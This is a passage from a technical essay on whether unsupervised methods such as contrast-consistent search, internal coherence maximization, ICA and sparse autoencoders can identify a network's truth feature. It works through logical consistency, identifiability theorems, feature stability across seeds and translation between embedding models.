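| A proposition and its negation have opposite labels | 2¹²⁸, about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| The labels respect "and", "or" and "not" | 8 |
| The labels match the facts | 1 |

The 256 propositions form 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation, so a condition on negation leaves one free choice per pair. A feature can still label both A and C "true" but "A and C" "false". If the labels must also respect "and" and "or", the labels of A, B and C determine all the others, because every proposition is a combination of these three. That leaves eight labellings, one for each of the eight worlds. The correct one describes the world in which A and C are true and B is false.

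No further logical condition can narrow down the eight. One proposition implies another when its set of worlds lies inside the other's set. If we shuffle the worlds, each set becomes another set of the same size, and all the implications still hold. But the shuffle can put any world in the place of the actual one, so we can't identify the actual world from the implications alone. Carnap had the same problem when he shuffled experiences. We need some information about the world itself, such as the fact that A is true. Hänni, who has outlined a general way to find concepts in a network from their relations to one another, compares contrast-consistent search to the coherence theory of truth, on which beliefs are true if they fit together. Adding a labelled example would bring in the correspondence theory, on which beliefs are true if they match the facts.

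The number of consistent labellings also doubles with each independent question, so 600 independent questions have 2⁶⁰⁰, exactly as many as the condition on negation allows. Any set of answers to the simple questions can be consistent, because logic only requires the answers to the compound questions to follow from the simple ones.

Simple statements that constrain one another are more useful. Hänni suggests using a restricted set of sentences, such as ones that place the height of a famous building between two values. Suppose we have ten statements: that a tower is taller than 100 metres, taller than 200 metres, and so on up to 1,000. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label them true or false, but only 11 are consistent, because a tower taller than 300 metres must also be taller than 200. Each of the 11 corresponds to a range of heights, and we can only find out which range is right by measuring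 the tower.

Richer conditions are therefore good at removing rivals that ignore what the statements mean. Suppose we add "Banana" or "Shed" at random to every question, including compound ones, and a feature answers "yes" whenever "Banana" appears. Its answer to "A and C" has an even chance of contradicting its answers to A and C, so the chance of no contradictions in 100 such cases is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A feature for the opinions of a character such as Alice is harder to remove. If Alice's opinions are consistent, they match one of the eight labellings, so consistency is a reason to prefer the truth over her opinions only if she contradicts herself.

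Allowing degrees of belief increases the number of candidates again. Hänni calls a set of probabilities coherent if it could come from spreading probability over the possible worlds. In the example, we could give each world a probability of 1/8, give one world 0.9 and divide the rest among the others, or choose any of infinitely many other distributions. If we also require every proposition to have a probability of 0 or 1, all the probability must go to one world, which leaves eight candidates again.

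A strict condition may also exclude the feature we want. In the online discussion of their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that a capable model would have fully coherent beliefs, because even approximately computing such beliefs is at least NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A model's own estimates may therefore contain contradictions that a simple fictional character's opinions do not. Another problem, which Hänni points out, is that English does not clearly distinguish "if P, then Q" from "P and Q" or from the probability of Q given P, so a researcher may impose the rule for one on a sentence that the model treats as another.

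### Do compound statements help in practice?

Compound statements can at least show which end of a direction means "true", as in the test with "and" that Burns and colleagues sketched. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout any of the eight consistent labellings makes it inconsistent, because "A or not A" is true in all eight and would become false. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023), used conjunctions to make the search fully unsupervised.

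Burns nevertheless worried that the open models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to read whether a compound statement was true. *CCS on compound sentences* describes a test on two later models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters. The test joined pairs of proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions with "and" or "or", and gave these percentages of correct classifications:

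| Model and test sentences | CCS, trained on simple sentences | CCS, trained on the same kind | Random probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, simple | 76 | 76 | 60 | 98 |
| Llama 2, "and" | 75 | 62 | 58 | 97 |
| Llama 2, "or" | 64 | 62 | 56 | 97 |
| Llama 3, simple | 76 | 76 | 65 | 98 |
| Llama 3, "and" | 75 | 75 | 57 | 97 |
| Llama 3, "or" | 61 | 60 | 55 | 97 |

If the test questions were new to the supervised probe, its accuracy shows that Burns's worry does not apply to these models. The truth of compound sentences was readable along a line, but the unsupervised search often failed to find it. On Llama 2, probes trained on "and" sentences classified those sentences less accurately than probes trained on simple sentences did. They also reliably answered only about 36% of the questions that the probes trained on simple sentences reliably answered, which suggests that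 the two searches found different features. On Llama 3, the figure was 78%.

The results for "or" were the worst on both models. This may be because "or" is ambiguous. If two answers are both right, a strict reader of "either this or that" would call the sentence false. The logician's rule counts it as true, so a researcher who imposed that rule would then penalize a model for reading "or" in an ordinary English sense.

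This test changed the sentences but kept the original loss, which covers only negation and confidence. *CCS on compound sentences* also suggests two new terms, so far untried:

loss for "and" = [p(x₁ and x₂) − p(x₁) × p(x₂)]²

loss for "or" = [p(x₁ or x₂) − p(x₁) − p(x₂) + p(x₁) × p(x₂)]²

The first term assumes that the probability that two claims are both true is the product of their probabilities, which holds only if the claims are independent or at least one is certain. Suppose x₁ says that a coin landed heads and x₂ says that the same coin landed tails. Each has a probability of 0.5, and "x₁ and x₂" has a probability of 0, but the loss would push that probability towards 0.25. A safer condition would require only that the probability of "x₁ and x₂" be no higher than that of either part and no lower than p(x₁) + p(x₂) − 1.

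Burns came to think, after some initial doubt, that the new terms might also replace the confidence loss. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything no longer gets a perfect score, because the product rule requires 0.25 for each "and" sentence. But a probe could still get one by answering 0.5 to every simple sentence, 0.25 to every "and" sentence and 0.75 to every "or" sentence. These are the right probabilities for someone who knows nothing about any of the statements, so even with a full set of logical rules, something else must push the probe towards definite answers.

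### Can the model choose among the consistent labellings?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues used to compare authors of blog posts, adds a second requirement to logic. It looks for labels that a language model can predict from one another. Its score for a set of labelled examples D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the program hides the label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". α, usually 50, sets the weight of P(D).

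Trying every possible labelling would take too long, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try all the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
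4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount δ, keep it with probability e^(−δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The temperature, T, lets the search escape from a poor start. At first, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time. By the thousandth step, T has fallen to about 1.3, and the search accepts such a change only 2% of the time.

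Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four labellings. In two of them, the labels follow no single idea. One of these, for example, counts honesty as more harmless than lying but cheating as more harmless than writing correct code. The model has trouble predicting such labels from one another. Suppose it gives each hidden label a probability of 0.5 in these two cases and 0.9 when the labels follow one idea. The values of P(D) are then 4 × ln 0.5 ≈ −2.8 and 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.4. Multiplied by α, this gap of 2.4 becomes a difference of about 118 in the score.

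Two labellings remain, one that calls honesty and correct code harmless and one that calls lying and cheating harmless. The model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty, so ICM needs no separate step to choose between them. When Wen and colleagues started the search with eight wrong labels, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

The table compares models trained on ICM's labels with two alternatives, CCS and models trained on external labels. The external labels are correct for the first two tasks and are one person's judgements for the third, which asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

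| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Comparing two replies | 53% | 68% | 66% |

The comparison with CCS is uneven because ICM's labels were used to retrain the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a linear probe, though Wen and colleagues did use CCS's best layer and the better of its two signs. They also cannot rule out that Llama's training data included some of the test questions. Even so, ICM came close to matching correct labels, and CCS did not.

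Mutual predictability selects the concept, and logic contributes little to this success beyond keeping the search from giving every example the same label. A contradiction between two examples lowers the score by only 2 points, as much as a 4% drop in the probability of a single label, which is why ICM needs a separate step to repair contradictions. Removing the logical condition made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, but on the comparison of replies, the search then almost always gave every example the same label.

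ICM therefore selects what is familiar to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description in a code based on that model. It proves that optimizing coherence improves the model when the model's probabilities closely approximate those of the process that produced the data. It also notes that the training pipeline as a whole is only semi-supervised. The information that picks one consistent labelling out of many comes from the model's training text.

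Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, made pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun", and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. This person's preferences are perfectly consistent and follow a simple rule, but they don't match what the model associates with a good poem.

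Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a way to rule out other prominent features that satisfy the logical conditions. It rules out labels assigned by coin toss, which can't be predicted from one another. But it may not rule out a feature like the added word. Suppose each proposed answer ended in "Banana" or "Shed", with "Banana" on at most one answer to each question. Labelling the "Banana" answers true would create no contradiction, and a model that had learned the pattern could predict every label with near certainty.

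### Are there few rivals or many?

A network may contain far fewer consistent points of view than logic allows, so checking them all might be feasible. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the hope behind CCS was that only a handful of features would pass its test, so researchers could check each one and find the one that represents the model's knowledge. The argument for a small number is that training encourages a model to represent a point of view only if this helps it predict text. Knowing whether a statement is true, or whether people generally believe it, helps predict many texts, while knowing one politician's opinion helps only when the text gives a reason to consider it. Even with 1,024 candidates, ten yes-or-no tests can single out one of them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Some tests would need no labels. For instance, on a question that nobody can answer, a feature for what people believe should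 stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own estimate might be near 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues expect many rival features, although they acknowledge lacking solid empirical evidence. They are thinking of future systems that can simulate many other agents and represent what each agent knows much as they represent their own knowledge. Since a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, there may be too many to check. Some may become prominent only with a particular prompt, so a list made with one prompt could leave out the model's own knowledge.

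Their most troubling example is an imagined agent that disagrees with the model on a single point. Imagining what would follow if it were wrong about something can help a model make a decision, so it may represent a point of view that agrees with its own on everything except the question we want to ask. No test on other questions would separate the two. The test with unanswerable questions would also fail, because the imagined agent need not be human and could be just as confident as the model. They gave a 70% probability that unsupervised methods based on consistency would not directly help to make AI systems safe, and more than 95% for CCS.

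Three things would substantially change their minds:

- a demonstration, from the workings of the network, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates;
- an unsupervised loss whose logical form gives a strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a search has found.

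Given the number of possible worlds, logic alone seems unable to meet the second condition. A loss built from "and", "or" and "not" gives every consistent point of view the same score, so it would need a term for a property that distinguishes the system's own. Farquhar and colleagues tried to think of such a property and failed. The first condition looks more promising to me methodologically, because it concerns a network's mechanism, which researchers can study directly.

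One participant in the discussion objected that a model trained only to imitate human writing has no knowledge of its own. On this view, the closest thing is a kind of average human opinion, which the model adjusts to suit the supposed author of a text. Burns also doubts that current models have beliefs in any deep sense. If no feature represents the model's own knowledge, a search for one can still reach a low loss by finding some other consistent feature.

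### Do other concepts have more distinctive patterns?

Hänni describes contrast-consistent search as a case of Ramsification, the step that turns a theory into its Ramsey sentence. The same method could be used for any concept, by writing down how it relates to other concepts and then looking for features that stand in those relations. Hänni expects that some convoluted set of meanings will always fit, and proposes admitting only features that the network has learned to use. This is another appeal to natural relations, in which what counts as natural depends on what the network has learned. It helps only if the network hasn't also learned other features that stand in the same relations.

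Consistency conditions on rankings rule out most sets of answers but still leave more than one feature. Five items form ten pairs, and for each pair we can say which item comes first, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers. Most of these contain a circle, in which one item beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 sets are transitive, meaning that they put the items in a single order with no circles. For ten items, the transitive share drops to about one in ten million. Yet "larger", "better" and "preferred by Alice" all obey the same rules, and each can put the five items in any of the 120 orders. The rules also can't distinguish "larger" from "smaller", because a reversed ranking still obeys all of them. Truth is different in this respect, since a condition on "and" reveals which end of a truth direction means "true".

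Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, adapted CCS to rankings. The simplest version asks about pairs, such as "Is China larger than Canada?", and treats the answers "Yes" and "No" as a contrast pair. This takes many questions and can produce circles. Another version gives the model one text per item, such as "The size of China is", followed by a blank. A linear probe turns the activation at the blank into a score between 0 and 1, and the scores put the items in order. One of the losses for training this probe compares the scores s of two items and requires a gap of at least m between them:

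min{max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m)}

With a margin of m = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.3 give min{0.6, 0} = 0. Swapping the scores also gives 0, because the loss contains no information about which item should come first.

Every probe satisfies transitivity in this version, because it gives each item a single score and so always produces a ranking. The margin does not favour a particular order either. The scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all differ by at least 0.2, so they have zero loss whichever item gets which score. A linear probe can normally put five activations in a space of hundreds of dimensions into any of the 120 possible orders. This is the counterpart of Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, and it is even closer to Newman's argument, because for almost any set of items, some direction puts them in order.

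Stoehr and colleagues also tried a loss for three items at a time and one for a whole list. The whole-list loss gives each item a row of yes-or-no answers to "is its rank at least 1, at least 2, and so on?", so the third of four ranks becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. For a list of four, it requires the columns to add up to 4, 3, 2 and 1, which forces the items into different ranks. But these losses also treat all the items alike, so exchanging two items' scores leaves the total loss unchanged.

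In practice, the probes often found the intended order. Stoehr and colleagues used six collections of rankings, including countries by size, adjectives by intensity and product reviews by how favourable they were. On two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, the probes beat the models' prompted answers, and on the larger MPT-7B they did at least as well. Since the losses do not favour the intended order, the probes must find it for some other reason, most plausibly the prompt. "The size of China is" names the criterion, and representing size prominently at that point would help a model fill in the blank.

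Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, openly rely on this kind of prominence. They gave models two texts and a sentence of the form "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice", ending in either "1" or "2". After centring, they applied PCA to the differences within these contrast pairs, assuming that the model's judgement is usually the most salient thing that varies. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on six data sets of text quality and common-sense reasoning. The unsupervised probes agreed with human judgements better than prompting did for every model except the smallest.

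Supervised probes did better still, and they gained more on text quality than on common sense. Maiya and colleagues explain this by the subjectivity of criteria such as coherence and empathy, where labels help a probe match the raters' judgments. We would also expect this result if the most salient feature were similar to the raters' concept but not identical to it. Different notions of "better" mostly agree when a question has a definite answer but diverge when it doesn't, and a probe cannot identify the raters' notion from the pattern that all of them share.

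Preferences have a richer structure than rankings, but that structure is no better at singling out one feature. Economists use a set of axioms to describe a rational agent's preferences among gambles. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it assigned a number, or utility, to each outcome and ranked gambles by their average utility. One could search a network for a feature that satisfies the axioms, but Hänni notes that ranking gambles by the average of any quantity also satisfies them. Suppose the prizes are an apple and a fig, and we rank gambles by the expected number of letters in the prize's name. The apple scores 5, the fig scores 3, and an even chance of either scores 4, just as if the letter counts were utilities. Hänni suggests using prompts or further training to make a model's preferences more salient, which again relies on more than the axioms.

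Hänni's example from physics leaves a different kind of ambiguity. A network trained to predict how a physical system develops might represent energy and momentum, and we could search for them by looking for features that stay constant over time but differ between systems. If two quantities stay constant, so does every weighted sum of them. The search could therefore find the right plane in activation space without identifying which two directions in it represent energy and momentum.

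## Which assumptions make a hidden feature identifiable?

Unlabelled data can identify hidden features only under assumptions about how the features vary and how they combine. Statisticians worked this out independently of Newman, while trying to recover separate signals from recordings that mix them. They call the hidden quantities behind the data factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews when the data determine these factors.

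They call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always lead to different distributions of the data. In their example, a program simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2.

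### Why can't we tell rotated factors apart?

Suppose that two hidden factors, s₁ and s₂, vary from text to text. They are independent, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

Each new factor also has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The average of t₁t₂ is half the difference between the variances of s₂ and s₁, which is zero, so the new factors are uncorrelated. Gaussian factors combined in this way are independent if they are uncorrelated, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one.

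Unlabelled data can't distinguish s₁ and s₂ from the rotated features t₁ and t₂ because the cloud of points is round. The density of points at (s₁, s₂) depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre, which a rotation leaves unchanged. For example, a text with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1 has t₁ = √2 and t₂ = 0, and both pairs of squares add up to 2. But s₁ and t₁ are different features, with opposite signs on a quarter of all texts. If s₁ represented truth, a researcher who chose t₁ would misclassify a quarter of the statements and could not detect the mistake from the unlabelled data.

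Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many equally good pairs of factors. The description "a linear mixture of two independent standard Gaussian factors" is not trivial, because most data sets don't fit it, but it doesn't single out one pair.

### How do non-Gaussian factors help?

If the factors are not Gaussian, the cloud is no longer round. Let s₁ and s₂ be two independent tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as −1, and rotate them as before:

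| s₁ | s₂ | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The new factors still have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, but they are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. Requiring independent factors therefore rules out t₁ and t₂. The four points form a square, and only eight rotations and reflections map a square onto itself. These only exchange the two factors or reverse their signs.

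Independent component analysis (ICA) generalizes this. Suppose the observed data are x = As, where the factors s are independent and A is an invertible matrix of mixing weights. If at most one factor is Gaussian, the data determine the factors up to their order, scale and sign. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved this in the 1950s.

To find the factors, Hyvärinen and colleagues search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian, because a sum of independent quantities tends to look more Gaussian than its parts. The average fourth power is one way to measure how Gaussian the data look. It is 3 for a standard Gaussian, 1 for the coin toss s₁ and 2 for the mixture t₁.

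### Why do nonlinear mixtures bring the problem back?

Linear ICA assumes that the data are weighted sums of the factors. If we allow any smooth, invertible function instead, independence is no longer enough to identify the factors. Darmois showed why in 1952 with a construction that turns any two continuous variables into a pair of independent ones.

In a group of children, age and height are strongly related. If we replace each child's height by its percentile among children of the same age, the relation disappears, because a tenth of five-year-olds and a tenth of ten-year-olds are in the lowest tenth for their age. Age and height percentile are therefore independent, and together they determine height. We could just as well keep height and replace age by its percentile among children of the same height. If independence is the test, age is a hidden factor in the first description and height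 is one in the second.

We can also start with any smooth combination of age and height and apply the same construction. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) concluded in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions unless we limit the mixing functions. This result is closer to Newman's than the rotation was. "Some invertible function turns these data into independent factors" is true of almost any continuous data, so it is trivial and doesn't pick out particular factors.

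In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a related theorem about disentanglement, the attempt to train networks in which each coordinate represents one factor. For any set of two or more independent continuous factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. You can construct one by stretching each factor until it is Gaussian, rotating the results, and undoing the stretching. In the nonlinear case, therefore, assuming that the factors are non-Gaussian is not enough to identify them.

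To test whether the problem arises in practice, they then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods, six settings of each and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. No score they could compute without labels reliably distinguished the good networks from the bad ones. Settings that worked well on one data set were also little help on another, where networks trained with them matched or beat a randomly chosen network in only 59% of trials.

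The theorem covers arbitrary data, though, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some methods to favour the right solution. Relying on this requires an assumption about both the method and the data, and the experiment suggests that the assumptions built into the usual methods aren't good enough.

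### What does an observed extra variable add?

Another way to restore uniqueness is to record something about the circumstances of each observation, such as its time or source. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) calls this an auxiliary variable. It doesn't have to reveal the value of any factor, but the distributions of the factors must change with it.

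Go back to the two Gaussian factors, and suppose that the texts come from an encyclopedia and an online forum:

| Source | Variance of s₁ | Variance of s₂ | Covariance of t₁ and t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forum | 4 | 1 | (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 |

The rotated factors look independent in the encyclopedia but not in the forum, so requiring independence within each source rules out t₁ and t₂ but keeps s₁ and s₂. If only the averages of the factors differed between the sources, the two clouds would have different centres but both would still be round, and the factors would again be independent within each source under every rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this case is an exception to their theorem.

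The theorem extends the idea to nonlinear mixtures. If there are n factors and the auxiliary variable changes k parameters of each, it must take at least nk + 1 values, and the parameters must change in sufficiently different ways. For two factors with changing variances, the auxiliary variable would need at least three values. Under some further conditions, the data determine the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each one. The rescaling can lose information, and in the simplest models the data determine only the square of each factor. On artificial data with five factors and 40 segments, the method recovered factors whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three methods that ignored the segments failed.

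### Do these theorems help to find truth?

The theorems apply only loosely to the search for truth. They concern factors that vary continuously, whereas contrast-consistent search looks for a feature with two values. Khemakhem and colleagues originally stated that their result also held for discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

A more basic obstacle is that truth is not independent of its most serious rivals. Suppose that 50 of 100 statements are true, and that people believe 45 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones:

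| | People believe it | People disbelieve it |
|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 5 |
| False | 5 | 45 |

Truth and popular belief agree on 90 statements, so a method that looks for independent features cannot return both. It could return truth together with "people are right about this", since people are right about 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones. But people are also right about 90% of the statements they believe and 90% of those they disbelieve, so popular belief and "people are right about this" are independent too. This pair has exactly the same distribution as the first. Assuming linearity would distinguish truth from popular belief only if the network represented truth linearly and popular belief nonlinearly.

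An auxiliary variable can separate two features only if it affects them differently. The pairing of texts in contrast-consistent search is an auxiliary variable, but it can't separate truth from the rival feature based on an added word, because both flip within every pair. It would be more useful to have sources that differ in how often people are right about the true statements and about the false ones. But we would have to know that the assumption behind the method holds for truth, and checking that requires labels.

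Even a successful analysis does not determine the order of the factors. Statisticians usually consider this harmless, since they want the whole set. But someone looking for the feature that represents truth would get a list of perhaps thousands of features and no way to tell from the analysis which one it is.

### Can sparsity or simplicity do the work of naturalness?

The theorems make features identifiable by restricting which ones count, much as Lewis's natural relations were meant to do. Assuming linearity excludes Darmois's construction, but it is not enough on its own because Gaussian factors can still be rotated.

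Many interpretability researchers add the assumption of sparsity, which is that only a few of a network's many features are active in any one text. They rely on it when they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …

Here the e's are directions, b is a constant, and most of the z's are zero for any given text. Training adjusts the directions to make the approximation as close as possible. In the most common version, called TopK, the autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest z's, such as 64, and sets the rest to zero.

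Assuming that features are sparse can rule out rotated versions of them. If a text activates only the first of two features, its activation is (1, 0), which has one nonzero coordinate. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same activation is (0.71, −0.71), which has two. A feature that is nearly always zero is also far from Gaussian, so assuming sparsity is similar to assuming non-Gaussian sources in ICA.

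If sparsity made features identifiable in practice, autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should find the same features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed, but it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, then tested larger TopK autoencoders. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, compared with 42% in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine autoencoders,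 about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others, and many of these had a clear interpretation.

The threshold is also lenient. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of just over 45 degrees, so t₁ would count as a match for s₁. These matches are not accidents, because unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, but two matching features can still be different.

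Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. Using the same threshold, they checked how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of the next word much more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed.

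Much of the instability looks like the rotation problem. The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the rotation problem can make features unstable, but not that it accounts for all the unstable features in GPT-2.

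The sparsity rule also affects how many features are stable across runs. An older type of autoencoder, which penalizes the total size of the z's, had only 0.3% unstable features and 81% stable ones at a similar level of sparsity. But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. So we can get more agreement between runs by imposing a stronger preference, but the agreement doesn't show that the preference matches how the network works.

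Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most of the stability across seeds disappeared, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. So a plausible explanation of a feature is weaker evidence for it than the feature's reappearance across seeds.

Simplicity in general has the weakness that Newman saw in "importance", because we need a standard for measuring it. The original and rotated Gaussian factors have equally short descriptions. In the table of statements, we can use "people are right about this" to define popular belief in terms of truth, or truth in terms of popular belief, and the two definitions are equally short. Which feature is simpler therefore depends on which features we start with. A network's own layout might supply a starting point,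 but contrast-consistent search tends to follow salience, which shows how easily such a preference leads to a rival feature.

### When is structure alone enough?

Structure alone can be enough to match two systems if the relation is fixed in advance and its pattern has no symmetries, meaning no ways of rearranging the members that leave the pattern unchanged. Suppose one model gives four words the similarities on the left, and another gives four unnamed points the similarities on the right:

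| Named words | Similarity | Unnamed points | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.9 | Q–S | 0.9 |
| car–tax | 0.5 | P–R | 0.5 |
| dog–car | 0.4 | Q–R | 0.4 |
| cat–car | 0.3 | R–S | 0.3 |
| dog–tax | 0.2 | P–Q | 0.2 |
| cat–tax | 0.1 | P–S | 0.1 |

Q and S must be "cat" and "dog" in some order, and P and R must be "car" and "tax". Q and R are as similar to each other as "dog" and "car", so Q is "dog" and R is "car", which makes S "cat" and P "tax". This is the only one of the 24 possible matchings that preserves all six similarities. If the similarities had formed Newman's ring, with four equal high values and two equal low ones, eight matchings would have worked.

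The number of successful matchings always equals the number of symmetries. If two different matchings both preserve the pattern, we can follow one from the first system to the second and the other back again, and the result is a symmetry of the first system. This also explains several earlier failures:

| Description | Changes that leave it intact | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent standard Gaussian factors | Any rotation | The directions of the factors |
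| Opposite values within N contrast pairs | Exchanging the halves of any of the pairs, in 2ᴺ ways | How to label the questions |
| The rules for "and", "or" and "not" | Any shuffle of the possible worlds | Which world is actual |

### Translating between models without shared texts

The best evidence that real networks have patterns distinctive enough to match comes from text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models generally use incompatible coordinates, but in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one model's embeddings into another's without having both models' embeddings of any text.

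Their method, vec2vec, used a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other, all from a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. It trains a network to translate in both directions under three main requirements:

- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return the original.
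- The similarities among a group of embeddings should be the same before and after translation.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings (800 for tweets) belonged to the same text. A pair of models counts as related here if both started from the same type of network:

| Test | Correct without translation | Correct with vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia texts, related models | 99–100% | 99–100% |
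| Wikipedia texts, unrelated models | 0% | 82–100% |
| Tweets, unrelated models | 0% | 53–100% |
| Medical records, unrelated models | 0% | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia texts, to or from CLIP | not applicable | 0–72% |

The results for related models show little, because their embeddings already matched without any translation. The results for unrelated models are impressive on texts like those used in training, but much weaker on medical records and for CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. On one pair of unrelated models, removing either the requirement to preserve similarities or the there-and-back requirement reduced accuracy from 91% to zero, so preserving similarities was necessary but not sufficient for this method.

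Training was also unreliable. Within a fixed budget, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy for related models, but only 3 of 15 did for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs for their main results. Someone with no shared texts to check accuracy against would need another way to recognise a good run.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got more stable results with a method that relies on similarities more directly:

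1. Group each model's embeddings into 20 clusters.
2. Calculate how similar the centres of the clusters are to one another within each model.
3. Search for the matching of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
4. Repeat this 30 times, and use the results to pair each embedding from the first model with an average of similar ones from the second.
5. Fit a rotation to these pairs, then refine it.

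There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match 20 clusters, so a good match is unlikely to be luck. With about 26,000 texts per model and no overlap, the method was 96 to 100% accurate on the same pairs of models. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. One pair often gave poorer results until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Dar conjectures that the similarities contain enough information to make the matching unique, but does not prove it.

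Newman's argument does not apply to these results because it relies on the freedom to define a relation that makes the objects fit the pattern. Here, a fixed formula gives the similarity of any two embeddings in both models. If the models organised texts in unrelated ways, no matching between their embeddings would preserve these similarities. The success of the translation is therefore an empirical finding about the models. It also depends on both models having learned from human language and both samples having come from the same collection of texts, which need not be true in other cases.

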